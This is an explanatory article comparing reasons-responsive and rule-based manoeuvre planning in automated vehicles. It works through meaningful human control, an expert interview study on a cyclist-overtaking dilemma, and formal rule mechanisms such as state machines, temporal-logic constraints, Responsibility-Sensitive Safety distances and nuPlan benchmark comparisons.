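# Reasons-responsive manoeuvre planning in automated vehicles, compared with rule-based execution

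## What would it mean for a vehicle's planner to respond to reasons?

An automated vehicle is one in which software does some or all of the driving. The planner is the part of that software that chooses manoeuvres, which are short driving actions such as overtaking, merging or yielding. In rule-based execution, the planner follows fixed rules that engineers set in advance, without weighing what the rules are for. In reasons-responsive planning, engineers try to build a planner whose choice of manoeuvre changes appropriately when the relevant human reasons change. The two kinds of planner may drive identically on an empty road, but they behave differently in ordinary traffic, where one person's good reason to go conflicts with another's good reason to wait.

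### The cyclist case

Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, put one such situation to a group of experts. A passenger is riding to work in an automated vehicle and has an important meeting. At its present speed, the vehicle will arrive on time, in 20 minutes. A solid double yellow line, which vehicles may not cross, divides the road. A cyclist ahead is travelling at half the vehicle's speed. No safe passing zone is in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

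The vehicle can stay behind the cyclist, but each stretch of road then takes twice as long, and a 20-minute trip would take 40 minutes if the cyclist stayed in front throughout. It can squeeze past without crossing the line, but this endangers the cyclist. In a lane three metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide leaves 1.2 metres for the cyclist and the gap between them. Or it can cross the line, which gives the cyclist room and gets the passenger to the meeting but breaks the law. The safety of crossing also depends on how accurately the vehicle estimates whether anyone is coming the other way.

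Suryana names three stakeholders, meaning people or bodies whose reasons count in the decision. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance, and the road policymaker wants everyone to stay in their lanes for safety. Staying behind the cyclist fails the passenger, squeezing past fails the cyclist, and crossing the lane line fails the policymaker. Drivers stuck behind the vehicle would add a fourth set of reasons, mostly supporting the passenger's.

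### From route to steering

Driving software usually divides its work into stages. Perception software turns sensor data into a picture of the surroundings, and prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. A route stage picks the roads. A manoeuvre stage picks the next driving action, which here is to follow the cyclist or to pass. A trajectory stage turns that action into an exact path with a speed at every point, including when to pull out, how far, and when to return. If no safe trajectory exists, the planner goes back and chooses another manoeuvre. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and braking commands and corrects them many times a second. Some developers train a single neural network to do several of these jobs at once. A vehicle built this way still ends up behind the cyclist or in the other lane, so we can still ask what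 led it to do so.

These stages resemble a model of human driving that the traffic psychologist John Michon described in 1985. He divided the driver's task into strategic planning of the trip, tactical manoeuvring and operational control of the vehicle, with the higher levels constraining the lower. As Suryana recounts, the philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio adapted this model in 2020 by adding a fourth, moral level on top for values and norms. In the cyclist case, protecting life and obeying the law are moral decisions, choosing this road and aiming to arrive by nine are strategic, passing or following is tactical, and turning the wheel is operational.

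The usual software has no separate stage for the moral level. Engineers settle moral matters before the trip by setting speed limits, minimum clearances and prohibitions, and the manoeuvre stage works within those constraints. Much of the research on reasons-responsive planning is an attempt to let moral considerations affect the manoeuvre while the vehicle is driving.

### Reasons, motives and weight

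A reason here is a consideration that counts for or against an action. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, takes this definition from the philosopher Tim Scanlon and calls such reasons normative because they bear on what someone ought to do. On the dominant view, they are facts, so my grandmother's illness is a reason for me to visit her even if I haven't heard about it yet. A motivating reason is the reason for which a person actually acts. Veluwenkamp follows Donald Davidson in treating it as a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire, that together cause the action and make sense of it.

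A person can have a motive for doing something without having a normative reason to do it. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If no rain is coming, she has a motive for taking the umbrella but no normative reason. People can be wrong about the facts, as Alida is in that case, or about how much the facts matter. A passenger who urges the vehicle to pass because his watch is ten minutes fast and he thinks he is late makes Alida's kind of mistake. A passenger who sees the cyclist but thinks motorists need not care about a cyclist's safety has the facts right but misjudges their importance.

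Reasons also have weight, and an outweighed reason still counts. Suppose the vehicle rightly stays behind the cyclist. The meeting is still a reason to pass, and would probably be enough to justify passing if the solid line became a broken one. Meanwhile, it supports smaller steps, such as turning onto another road that is just as short. If a message arrives cancelling the meeting, that reason is gone. In both cases, an observer at the roadside sees a car behind a bicycle. To tell an outweighed reason from an absent or ignored one, the observer would have to know what the vehicle would do if the circumstances were different.

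### Meaningful human control

The best-developed account of machines that respond to reasons comes from a debate about weapons. Campaigners and governments had asked that autonomous weapons remain under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one and briefly extended it to self-driving cars. They wanted to prevent responsibility gaps, where a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

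Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of personal responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that produced it is the person's own and responds to reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of rescue in the street, for example, may fully accept that there is reason to go out and help but be unable to do so because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as an extension of the process through which people act, and turn the theory's two requirements into necessary conditions on the system.

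The tracking condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This sense of "responsive" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would have believed otherwise had the facts been otherwise. An image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies illustrates the point. It did well on new photographs, but it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Its good results concealed that it was tracking the wrong property. A vehicle could go wrong in the same way if it stayed behind cyclists on roads with a solid line, where it would look considerate, but passed too close to them everywhere else.

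Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and should stay still when only the humidity changes. Tracking therefore also requires a vehicle to ignore irrelevant factors, which it would fail to do if it gave cyclists more or less room depending on the colour of their jackets.

Tracking is a weaker demand than good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to follow human reasons but leave open whose, so the reasons may come from designers or legislators as well as users. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may satisfy the condition, since the weapon follows the commander's bad reasons. Calling a reason "relevant" is itself a moral judgement, so people who disagree about which reasons are relevant will disagree about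 whether a given vehicle tracks the right ones.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set a stricter standard for cars than the cyclist case might suggest. They write that an automated vehicle should be able to always comply with all the traffic rules set by the public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions too. Taken literally, this rules out crossing the line, so the vehicle can only follow the cyclist or squeeze past. The idea of tracking therefore does not by itself justify breaking a rule. Anyone who wants the vehicle to cross would have to argue separately that the reasons relevant on this road include more than the letter of the rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest designing roads so that the difficult encounter does not arise. A separate cycle path would prevent the cyclist case.

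The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects. The term comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. With machines, it can happen that no one meets the condition, because different people have the two kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commander is responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

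The same thing can happen in a car whose manufacturer relies on the driver to step in. *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2024) cites a range of two to 26 seconds for drivers to take over from the automation. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 28 to 360 metres in that time. A driver at the slow end of the range has a duty to intervene but, in an emergency, no real power to do so. Calvert and colleagues stress that meaningful human control does not require anyone to be operating the vehicle at the time. In the cyclist case, the responsible person might be the engineer who specified when the vehicle may cross a line, provided the engineer understood the consequences and accepted being accountable for them.

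### Near reasons and far ones

Several human reasons usually lie behind one movement of a vehicle. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged these reasons on a "proximity scale", which Veluwenkamp describes with their example of a car steering right. The driver intends to leave the highway, go home and get to bed early, and she wants to do well in her profession. The intention to steer right is proximal because it is simple and close in time to the movement. The plan to get home safely is more distal, and laws and moral values are more distal still. Proximity is relative, so the same plan can be distal compared with an intention to turn and proximal compared with a law. Calvert and colleagues describe proximal reasons as specific and personal, and distal ones as generic and implicit.

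The scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on the vehicle's behaviour, not by importance. The passenger's wish to pass the cyclist now is proximal. Arriving on time is more distant, and the policymaker's purpose in painting the line is more distant still, even though it reaches the vehicle through visible yellow paint. Whether the law should prevail over the passenger's wish is a separate question.

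Veluwenkamp points out that the items on this scale, which are intentions, plans, values and norms, are not strictly speaking reasons. Other work on the subject had defined reasons as whatever motivates and explains behaviour. Veluwenkamp argues that a system must instead track normative reasons, the facts that count in favour of an action, and that these occur at every distance on the scale. The argument draws on the theories of responsibility from which meaningful human control derives much of its appeal. A drug addict acts on motives, but the addict's inability to respond to the reasons for stopping undermines control. A vehicle that carried out a passenger's mistaken or reckless intentions would have the same defect.

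This seems right as an account of what control is for, but it makes the engineering harder. Software can record an intention that a passenger states, but no sensor can detect that a consideration counts in favour of something. A person has to judge that, either beforehand or at the time. A vehicle also risks being paternalistic if it sets aside what its passenger wants in favour of what somebody has decided the passenger has reason to do. This risk is smaller than it looks, because what people want is often one of the facts that count. Suryana adopts Veluwenkamp's definition, but describes each stakeholder to the experts by an intention that stands in for the underlying reason. Some such substitution is probably unavoidable in practice, and it is harmless as long as the intention and the reason support the same action.

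Veluwenkamp draws a second, more contentious consequence. If tracking is to help settle who is responsible, reasons must be able to differ from person to person. If everyone's reasons were the same, a vehicle that tracked one person's reasons would track everyone's, so tracking could not help identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that the framework conflicts with moral theories that hold that everyone has the same reasons, including many versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes.

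### The change-one-reason test

Nozick's conditionals suggest a practical test. The tester changes one reason in a scene, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the choice of manoeuvre changes in the right direction. The planner's choice is *m* = *P*(*s*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ), where *s* is the scene and each *r* is the strength of one reason. The planner responds to reason *i* if strengthening *r*ᵢ far enough moves *m* to an option that serves that reason better, and never moves it to one that serves the reason worse. An outweighed reason may need to grow a good deal before it changes the choice, so a planner that stays behind the cyclist when the meeting becomes slightly more urgent has not failed. But if it would stay behind however urgent the journey became, it does not respond to urgency, at least on that road. Since reasons are facts, changing a reason means changing something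 in the world, so the tester must change only the facts that make up that reason.

Suppose a planner has three rules: never cross a solid line, pass a cyclist only with 1.5 metres to spare, and otherwise drive at the speed limit. In the original scene, it stays behind the cyclist. The table shows what it does when each of five changes is made to the scene separately.

| Change to the scene | Direction in which the choice should move | What the three rules produce |
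|---|---|---|
| The solid line becomes a broken one | Towards overtaking | It overtakes |
| The cyclist stops and steps well onto the verge | Towards passing in the lane | It passes |
| The passenger urgently needs a hospital | Towards crossing the line | It stays behind |
| Police close the opposite lane to traffic, but the paint remains | Towards crossing the line | It stays behind |
| The cyclist's jacket is red instead of blue | No change | No change |

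The test cannot supply the moral judgements in the middle column. Someone who thinks that no private emergency counts against a traffic rule will see nothing wrong in the third row. The fourth row is like the case of the husky in the snow. If the line is there to keep vehicles out of the way of oncoming traffic, closing the lane removes much of the point of the rule, but the planner still responds to the painted line.

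Still, these three rules pass the test for the legal marking and for the cyclist's safety, and they correctly ignore the jacket. An engineer could add an exception for hospital trips, and the planner would then respond to that reason as well. Conversely, a planner designed to weigh reasons may well keep a few hard constraints that no plan may violate, whatever the gain. Where those constraints apply, competing reasons cannot override them, just as they cannot override the rules in a rule-based planner. The two kinds of planning therefore differ in degree. The difference depends on how many of the relevant reasons can change the choice and over how wide a range of circumstances, including those for which nobody wrote an exception.

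## Which reasons bear on a single manoeuvre?

The change-one-reason test needs a list of reasons to change. In the cyclist case, the researchers chose the three reasons themselves, one for each stakeholder. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed people who work on automated vehicles to find out what else might matter (*Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, 2026).

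### The interviews

The researchers contacted 35 experts through their own professional networks and then through referrals. Eighteen agreed to take part, 12 from academia and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. (The paper's figure of seven countries covers all 35 people contacted.) The experts' fields included motion planning, safety assurance, ethics, human factors and traffic psychology, and one specialised in law.

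Each interview took place by video call and was meant to last 45 to 60 minutes. The interviewer read the questions aloud from a shared screen and avoided commenting on the answers. The interviewer first asked general questions about what automated vehicles should consider when planning a manoeuvre, which moral aspects they should consider, and how these might affect the plan. The experts then watched a video of the cyclist case. They said what they believed the road users would do next, and why, and where people's intentions might conflict. Finally, they ranked the passenger, the cyclist and the policymaker by the importance of their intentions. The invitation had told the experts that the study was about trade-offs in overtaking, so they already had overtaking in mind when they answered the general questions.

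Suryana and colleagues divided the answers to the general questions into single statements. For each one, they recorded the behaviour the expert recommended, the reason for it, the people concerned and the decision level of the reason. If an expert wanted vehicles to slow down near pedestrians to keep them safe, slowing down was the behaviour and the pedestrians' safety was the reason. When an expert gave no explicit reason, the researchers inferred one from the context. They then grouped similar reasons into thirteen categories. All thirteen had appeared by the 14th interview, which suggests that a few more interviews with similar people would have added little, though interviews with different people might have added more.

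To check the coding, members of the team assigned decision levels independently and compared the results. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The team reports 0.77 for the moral level and 0.62 for the tactical level, each from one pair of coders. The values were only 0.11 to 0.22 for the strategic level and 0.00 to 0.18 for the operational level.

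Two coders can agree on most statements and still have a low kappa. If each labels five of 100 statements as operational and they have only one of those in common, they agree on 92 statements, yet kappa is about 0.16 because they disagree on eight of the nine statements that either labels operational. The team resolved all its disagreements by discussion to produce a single list, but another team might well have sorted the strategic and operational reasons differently.

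### Thirteen kinds of reason

The table summarises the decision levels at which the experts wanted each reason to affect the vehicle's behaviour, and the people with whom the researchers associated that behaviour. A dash means only that no expert raised the point. The researchers assigned behaviours to these levels in a separate, exploratory step, for which they give no agreement figures.

| Reason | Moral | Strategic | Tactical | Operational |
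|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | Lawmakers | – | Road users | Designers |
| Social appropriateness (seeming considerate to people outside) | Road users, public, local community | – | Road users | – |
| Environmental impact | Public, designers | Designers | – | – |
| Fairness | Public, road users | Designers | Vulnerable road users | – |
| Efficiency | – | Designers, occupants | Road users | – |
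| Acceptance (people's willingness to trust and use the vehicle) | – | Occupants | Occupants | – |
| Cultural adaptation | Lawmakers, local community | Designers, road users | Road users | – |
| Safety | Designers, public | Road users | Road users, vulnerable road users | Designers |
| Interaction management (reading others and signalling to them) | Designers, public | Designers | Occupants, road users, vulnerable road users | – |
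| Comfort | – | Designers, occupants | Occupants, road users | – |
| Continuous control (constant monitoring of the surroundings) | – | – | – | Designers |
| Control transition (timely warning before a driver takes over) | – | – | – | Designers, occupants |
| Vigilance and readiness (not relying on an alert driver) | – | – | – | Designers, occupants |

Safety is the only reason that appears at all four levels. Five of the categories (environmental impact, acceptance, continuous control, control transition, and vigilance and readiness) each come from a single expert's answers to the general questions. Suryana and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they accept that some categories, such as social appropriateness and acceptance, may overlap.

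The people in the table also have different roles. The table includes vulnerable road users because their safety is at stake. It includes designers mostly because they have to build a vehicle that behaves properly, which makes them candidates for responsibility under the tracing condition. An engineer would misread the table by treating everyone in it as a stakeholder with interests to satisfy.

### One reason at three levels

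Legal compliance involves different things at the moral, tactical and operational levels. At the moral level, several experts treated obeying traffic law as a duty to society. One of them, a human-factors researcher, thought the rules should guide a vehicle even when moral guidance is unclear. The legal specialist thought following the rules would spare the vehicle some ambiguous choices. At the tactical level, compliance means driving like a predictable "good driver", because other people rely on what they see the vehicle do. At the operational level, a consultant suggested that vehicles could warn others when someone runs a red light and record the breach, so the authorities can establish who was responsible.

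No expert mentioned compliance at the strategic level, but it can apply there. For example, a vehicle that may not cross solid lines could choose a road with a cycle path, or one with places where passing is legal.

When the vehicle is behind the cyclist, the moral demand applies whether or not anyone is coming. The tactical demand depends on other people expecting the vehicle to stay in its lane, so it weakens when the opposite lane is empty. The operational demand becomes more important if the vehicle crosses, because someone may later want to know why. A planner that treats legality as one fixed quantity would miss these differences, but one that treats every part as a separate reason may count overlapping reasons twice.

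Other reasons also change level with the situation. Efficiency is a strategic reason in route choice and a tactical one in decisions about overtaking. How much a reason matters can depend on the type of vehicle. Whether a driver can take over safely is a serious concern if the driver has to supervise the automation, but hardly matters if the vehicle never needs a driver.

The experts disagreed about how strictly vehicles should follow the law. An American safety consultant thought a vehicle should keep pace with surrounding traffic where that was safer than observing the posted limit, but should obey the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. Concern for safety could explain both answers, but a planner that was simply strict or flexible about the law would get one of them wrong.

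### What the experts said about the cyclist

Experts who predicted that the vehicle would stay behind the cyclist gave few kinds of reasons, mainly the law and safety. Some said engineers program these vehicles to obey traffic law, so the vehicle would not cross the line, and others said it would avoid the risk of a collision. Those who predicted overtaking mentioned the passenger's schedule, comfort, the frustration of drivers behind, safety and the law itself. One British consultant expected the vehicle to overtake because drivers in the UK may legally pass a cyclist travelling below 10 miles an hour. The cyclist in the scenario is moving at half the vehicle's speed, so that exception would apply only if the vehicle had been travelling below 20 miles an hour.

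Many of these predictions were about a human driver. Five experts imagined someone taking over from the automation and passing the cyclist, although the scenario mentions only a passenger. Under Veluwenkamp's definition, which the researchers share, a driver's impatience is a motive and a vehicle's programming is a cause. Either may explain a manoeuvre, but neither gives the vehicle a reason to perform it.

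Some experts went further and said what the vehicle should do. Only the legal specialist said it should follow the cyclist. The authors cite six experts for the view that it should overtake. These experts argued that a car close behind can make a cyclist uneasy, that slow traffic frustrates people and may lead to risky behaviour, and that stop-and-go driving increases emissions. They also mentioned the workload of a supervising driver and the risk of people losing confidence in an overly cautious vehicle. Several acknowledged that overtaking might break the law.

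The six-to-one split covers only seven of the 18 experts. The questions about the video asked what would happen, so experts' views about what should happen emerged only if they volunteered them. Later in the interview, the researchers asked the experts to rank staying behind, passing within the lane and passing in the opposite lane, as shown in the questionnaire in the preprint, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Neither the preprint nor the journal article analyses these rankings, which would be the most direct evidence of what the experts wanted.

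The greater variety of reasons for overtaking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one strong reason can outweigh several weak ones and the reasons may not be independent. Steadier traffic, less frustration and lower emissions may all result from the vehicle no longer holding up a queue.

### What the ranking implies

To rank the stakeholders, the experts had to answer a moral question about whose intentions "should be given the most importance". Seventeen of the eighteen did so. The other declined because they thought legal and safety obligations should settle the matter, not a trade-off between preferences. Twelve experts ranked the cyclist first, five the policymaker and none the passenger. No one ranked the cyclist last.

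Suryana and colleagues report only how often each stakeholder came first, second or third, but these totals determine the complete rankings if there were no ties. The five who put the policymaker first must have put the cyclist second, because nobody put the cyclist last. Of the twelve who put the cyclist first, five must have put the policymaker second and seven must have put the policymaker third, because those are the total times the policymaker came second and third.

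Each manoeuvre fails exactly one stakeholder, so we can work out which manoeuvre the planner would choose under each ranking if it applied the ranking strictly. A lower-ranked stakeholder would then affect the choice only between options that served the higher-ranked ones equally well.

| Ranking, most important first | Experts | Manoeuvre under a strict ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist, passenger, policymaker | 7 | Cross the line |
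| Cyclist, policymaker, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |
| Policymaker, cyclist, passenger | 5 | Stay behind |

On this reading, the experts favour staying behind by ten to seven, which is hard to reconcile with the six-to-one majority for overtaking in the open answers. The calculation is crude because it treats each stakeholder as either satisfied or not, and no expert said that the ranking should work this way. Another possible explanation is that the ranking leaves out many of the experts' reasons for overtaking, such as the drivers behind, emissions, and a cyclist who would rather have the car in front. The ranking includes only three stakeholders with one intention each, which is too few to represent the experts' reasoning.

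The ranking also depends on how strong each reason was in the scenario. If the passenger had needed to get to a hospital, some experts might have answered differently. The results support putting a cyclist's safety above a passenger's punctuality, but they do not show that cyclists' interests always outrank passengers'.

### Safety on both sides

Experts gave safety as a reason both for overtaking and for staying behind. A motion-planning researcher thought the vehicle should avoid the risk of overtaking. An American safety consultant thought that staying behind would disrupt traffic and create other risks. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the same reason can support opposite behaviours, depending on the situation and how people interpret it.

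This matters for any planner that gives reasons fixed weights. Suppose the planner scores each manoeuvre by adding up weighted reasons, and safety has a positive weight *w*. If *x* is the estimated safety of a manoeuvre, the contribution of safety to the choice is

*w* × (*x* for overtaking − *x* for following).

The two experts disagree about the direction of this contribution, and adjusting *w* can only change its size. Giving safety more weight would therefore not settle their disagreement, and would only increase the effect of whichever view is adopted.

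Whether safety favours crossing the line or staying behind the cyclist depends on the road, because the road affects the estimated risk of crossing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that following carries 3 units of risk, because the cyclist may wobble in front of the car and drivers behind may try something rash. Crossing carries 1 unit on a clear, straight road and 8 before a blind bend. With the same weight, *w*, in both places, safety favours crossing by 2*w* on the straight road and staying behind by 5*w* at the bend.

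So the finding rules out attaching a reason permanently to one manoeuvre, for instance by treating every crossing of the line as the less safe option, but it does not rule out fixed weights. Suryana goes somewhat further, writing that reasons do not function as "fixed values or isolated cost terms". This is a fair criticism of a cost term that ignores the surroundings, but it is less fair to a cost function that calculates the risk of each manoeuvre from sensor data, because such a function can favour crossing on one stretch of road and waiting on the next.

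The experts may also have had different people's safety in mind. If following is safer for oncoming drivers and overtaking is safer for the cyclist, someone has to decide how much each person's risk counts before combining them into a single figure for safety. Someone would still have to decide this if each person's safety had a separate weight, but the decision would then be visible.

### The three guidelines

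In the preprint, Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from these answers. Vehicles must always put safety first. They should act pragmatically where strict obedience to the law gets in the way of values such as comfort, efficiency or environmental quality, provided they fully maintain safety. Obeying the law remains the default, but carefully limited departures may be justified when a rule conflicts with more important values.

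The journal article keeps the general idea but makes it stricter. The safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first, ahead of the interests of better-protected people such as the passenger. Legal compliance is the default, and departures may be justified only if compliance conflicts with the safety of vulnerable users or with collective interests, such as avoiding confusion, discomfort or indirect risks to the public. Any departure must fully maintain safety and serve the public good, not just the convenience of the people in the vehicle.

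The two versions can give different answers in the cyclist case. If nobody is behind the vehicle and the opposite lane is clear, the passenger's lost time could be enough to justify crossing the line under the preprint's guidelines, but not under the revised ones. Crossing might also relieve the cyclist, who dislikes having a car close behind, but the vehicle could give the same relief by dropping back, which is legal and only adds time. That would leave the passenger's convenience as the only reason to cross. If ten cars were waiting behind, the revised guidelines might permit the manoeuvre, because the delay would then be a collective problem.

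The condition that safety be "fully maintained" needs more work. Pulling into the opposite lane always adds some risk, if only because the vehicle may have failed to detect an approaching car. Read literally, the condition would forbid every departure that did not make the road safer. One of the experts observed similarly that a vehicle allowed to take no risk might never move. The guidelines therefore need a threshold for acceptable risk, but they do not include one. They also do not specify who would have the legal authority to permit a departure.

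Suryana and colleagues say that the experts' shifting priorities make a fixed hierarchy of reasons difficult to implement, but their own first guideline sets a fixed priority. These are compatible if the vulnerable road user's safety always comes first and only the order below it varies. A planner built on the guidelines would then combine a strict priority with some weighing of the other reasons.

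### Does the study show that fixed rules are not enough?

Suryana and colleagues argue that several reasons at several levels bear on one manoeuvre, so planners must respond to all of them "rather than relying on rule-based execution alone". The interviews support part of this argument. A designer who thought only about traffic law and collisions would overlook considerations that many of the experts found important. The experts also gave plausible examples in which following the usual rule would not serve its purpose.

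The vehicle does not necessarily have to weigh these considerations on the road. The British exception for slow cyclists is a fixed rule, which a planner could execute by checking the cyclist's speed and whether the way is clear, without representing anyone's reasons. It would overtake a slow cyclist across the line and stay behind a faster one. Whoever decided that the exception was worth having would already have weighed the reasons. Designers can learn from a list of reasons what a good planner should take into account, but not whether to implement this through exceptions, rankings, weights or some other architecture.

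Evidence for the stronger claim would have to come from a comparison. Researchers could write the best set of rules they can, including exceptions, and then look for situations in which the rules still lead to a bad manoeuvre but a planner that weighs reasons does not. The interview study examined one traffic situation in detail and tested no planner. According to the study, nobody has yet built its priorities into a trajectory-planning system or validated the result.

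The sample also limits the moral conclusions. Eighteen people recruited through professional contacts are enough to discover reasons that a designer might have missed, but too few to establish how common a view is. The researchers describe the findings as reflecting mainly Western norms. None of the experts took part as a representative of cyclists, and the researchers name regulators among the groups that future studies should include. The experts ranked the road policymaker's intention, but the sample included no road policymaker who could explain the purpose of the line.

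Expertise in automated vehicles is most useful for predicting what such a vehicle will do. It gives no special authority on how much delay a passenger should tolerate so that the vehicle obeys a traffic law, or how much risk a cyclist should bear for the passenger's sake. The one participant with legal expertise was the only one to say outright that the vehicle should stay behind. That is a reason to ask more lawyers before treating the majority's willingness to cross the line as settled, though one person's answer cannot show that lawyers in general would agree.

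## What does executing fixed rules achieve, and where does it fail?

Engineers give automated vehicles fixed rules in three main forms, and a single vehicle may use all three. State machines determine the next manoeuvre, logical constraints exclude trajectories that would break a traffic law, and safety envelopes keep the vehicle a minimum distance from other road users.

### State machines

A condition-action rule pairs a test with a response, such as braking when an object blocks the lane. Engineers often organise these rules into a state machine, which is a list of states and the conditions for switching between them. For the cyclist case, four states might be enough: cruising, following, overtaking and returning to the lane. The planner switches from cruising to following when a slower road user comes within a set distance. It switches from following to overtaking if the line is broken,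 the opposite lane is clear for a set distance, and there is room to pass the cyclist with 1.5 metres of clearance. It checks these conditions many times a second. On a road with a solid line, the first condition is never met, so the planner keeps following for as long as the cyclist is in front.

Another rule sets the vehicle's speed while it follows. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, use as a baseline. With the usual exponent of 4, it calculates acceleration as

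d*v*/d*t* = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*₀/*g*)²]

Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *g* the gap to the road user in front, *g*₀ the desired gap and *a* the maximum acceleration. When the vehicle follows a cyclist travelling at half the target speed, its acceleration reaches zero when *g* is about 1.03 times *g*₀. The vehicle settles at that distance and, because the formula has no term for lost time, stays there however long it is delayed.

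### Traffic law as a hard constraint

Temporal logic is a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, with operators such as "always" and "until". An engineer could write two of the rules for the cyclist case as

always (the line is solid → the vehicle does not cross it)

always (the vehicle is passing a cyclist → the gap is at least 1.5 metres)

The planner generates candidate trajectories, and a checker goes through each one step by step. If the rules are hard constraints, the checker eliminates any trajectory that puts a wheel over the solid line at even one step, whatever the reason for crossing. The planner then picks the best of the remaining candidates. In the cyclist case, the first rule eliminates crossing the line and the second eliminates squeezing past, which leaves only following the cyclist.

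### Safety envelopes

Researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. Its best-known rule sets a minimum following distance by assuming the worst. The road user in front brakes as hard as possible, while the vehicle behind keeps accelerating during its response time and only then brakes. The distance is

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

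or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the vehicle's speed, *u* the speed of the cyclist in front, ρ the response time and *a* the vehicle's highest acceleration during that time. The vehicle can count on braking at *b*, and the cyclist can brake at no more than *B*. The first three terms give the distance the vehicle needs to stop, and the last gives the cyclist's stopping distance.

Suppose the vehicle approaches at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour, and the cyclist is travelling at 7 metres per second. With a response time of half a second and values of 2, 4 and 6 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*, the minimum distance is 31 metres. Once the vehicle has slowed to the cyclist's speed, the minimum falls to just under 8 metres. If the gap is smaller than the minimum, the vehicle has to brake. The formula doesn't include road markings or how a cyclist feels with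 a car 8 metres behind.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules make a vehicle predictable. An engineer can predict what the state machine above will do behind a cyclist, and people who encounter the vehicle regularly can learn what to expect. A passenger who is running late can't make it take a risk that the rules forbid.

Engineers can also verify rules before anyone rides in the vehicle. If a state machine depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, and a program can check that none of them leads to overtaking across a solid line. No one can list every case in this way for a neural network, even a small one with two million parameters. But verification depends on assumptions. For example, the following distance is safe only if the cyclist cannot brake harder than *B* and the sensors measure the gap correctly.

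After a crash, investigators can look up which rule the planner applied and what triggered it. They can then find out who wrote the rule, which helps meet the tracing condition. Fixed rules can also make treatment more equal. A 1.5-metre rule gives the same room to every cyclist the vehicle detects, whereas a planner trained on human driving might copy drivers who pass some cyclists more closely than others.

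Even a simple fixed check can prevent many collisions. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) combined a rule-based planner with a largely learned one and rejected any trajectory on which they predicted an at-fault collision within two seconds. In 1,118 simulated scenes, the combined system caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. The researchers inspected those 16 and judged that faults in the benchmark made ten of them unavoidable for any planner.

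### Rules against learning in simulation

Most comparisons of rule-based and learned planners use nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The tests are closed-loop, so the vehicle must continue from wherever its own choices have taken it. Each 15-second scene receives a score from 0 to 100 for progress, time to collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. The score usually drops to zero if the vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road, drives against traffic or makes no progress. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the vehicle under test. The simulator gives the planner the true position of everything, so the tests don't measure the effects of perception faults.

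In 2023, Dauner and colleagues introduced a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It runs the Intelligent Driver Model at five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates the 15 resulting trajectories and picks the one with the best score. If it expects a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard. It beat the best learned planner in the comparison by 20 points. The Intelligent Driver Model alone, by then more than 20 years old, also beat that learned planner, by 76 to 73 with one kind of traffic and 77 to 72 with the other.

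Learned planners have since closed most of the gap on the standard scenes. In *CaRL* (2025), a planner that learned by trial and error in simulation scored 91.3 with recorded traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, within two points of PDM-Closed. Most recently, in *ExecDiffuser* (2026), Pei, Liang and colleagues trained a planner to generate several trajectories and choose well among them.

| Scenes | Other traffic | PDM-Closed | Learned planner |
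|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2023 | Recorded | 93 | 73 (PlanCNN) |
| Standard, 2023 | Reactive, rule-based | 92 | 72 (PlanCNN) |
| Standard, 2026 | Recorded | 92.8 | 92.4 (ExecDiffuser) |
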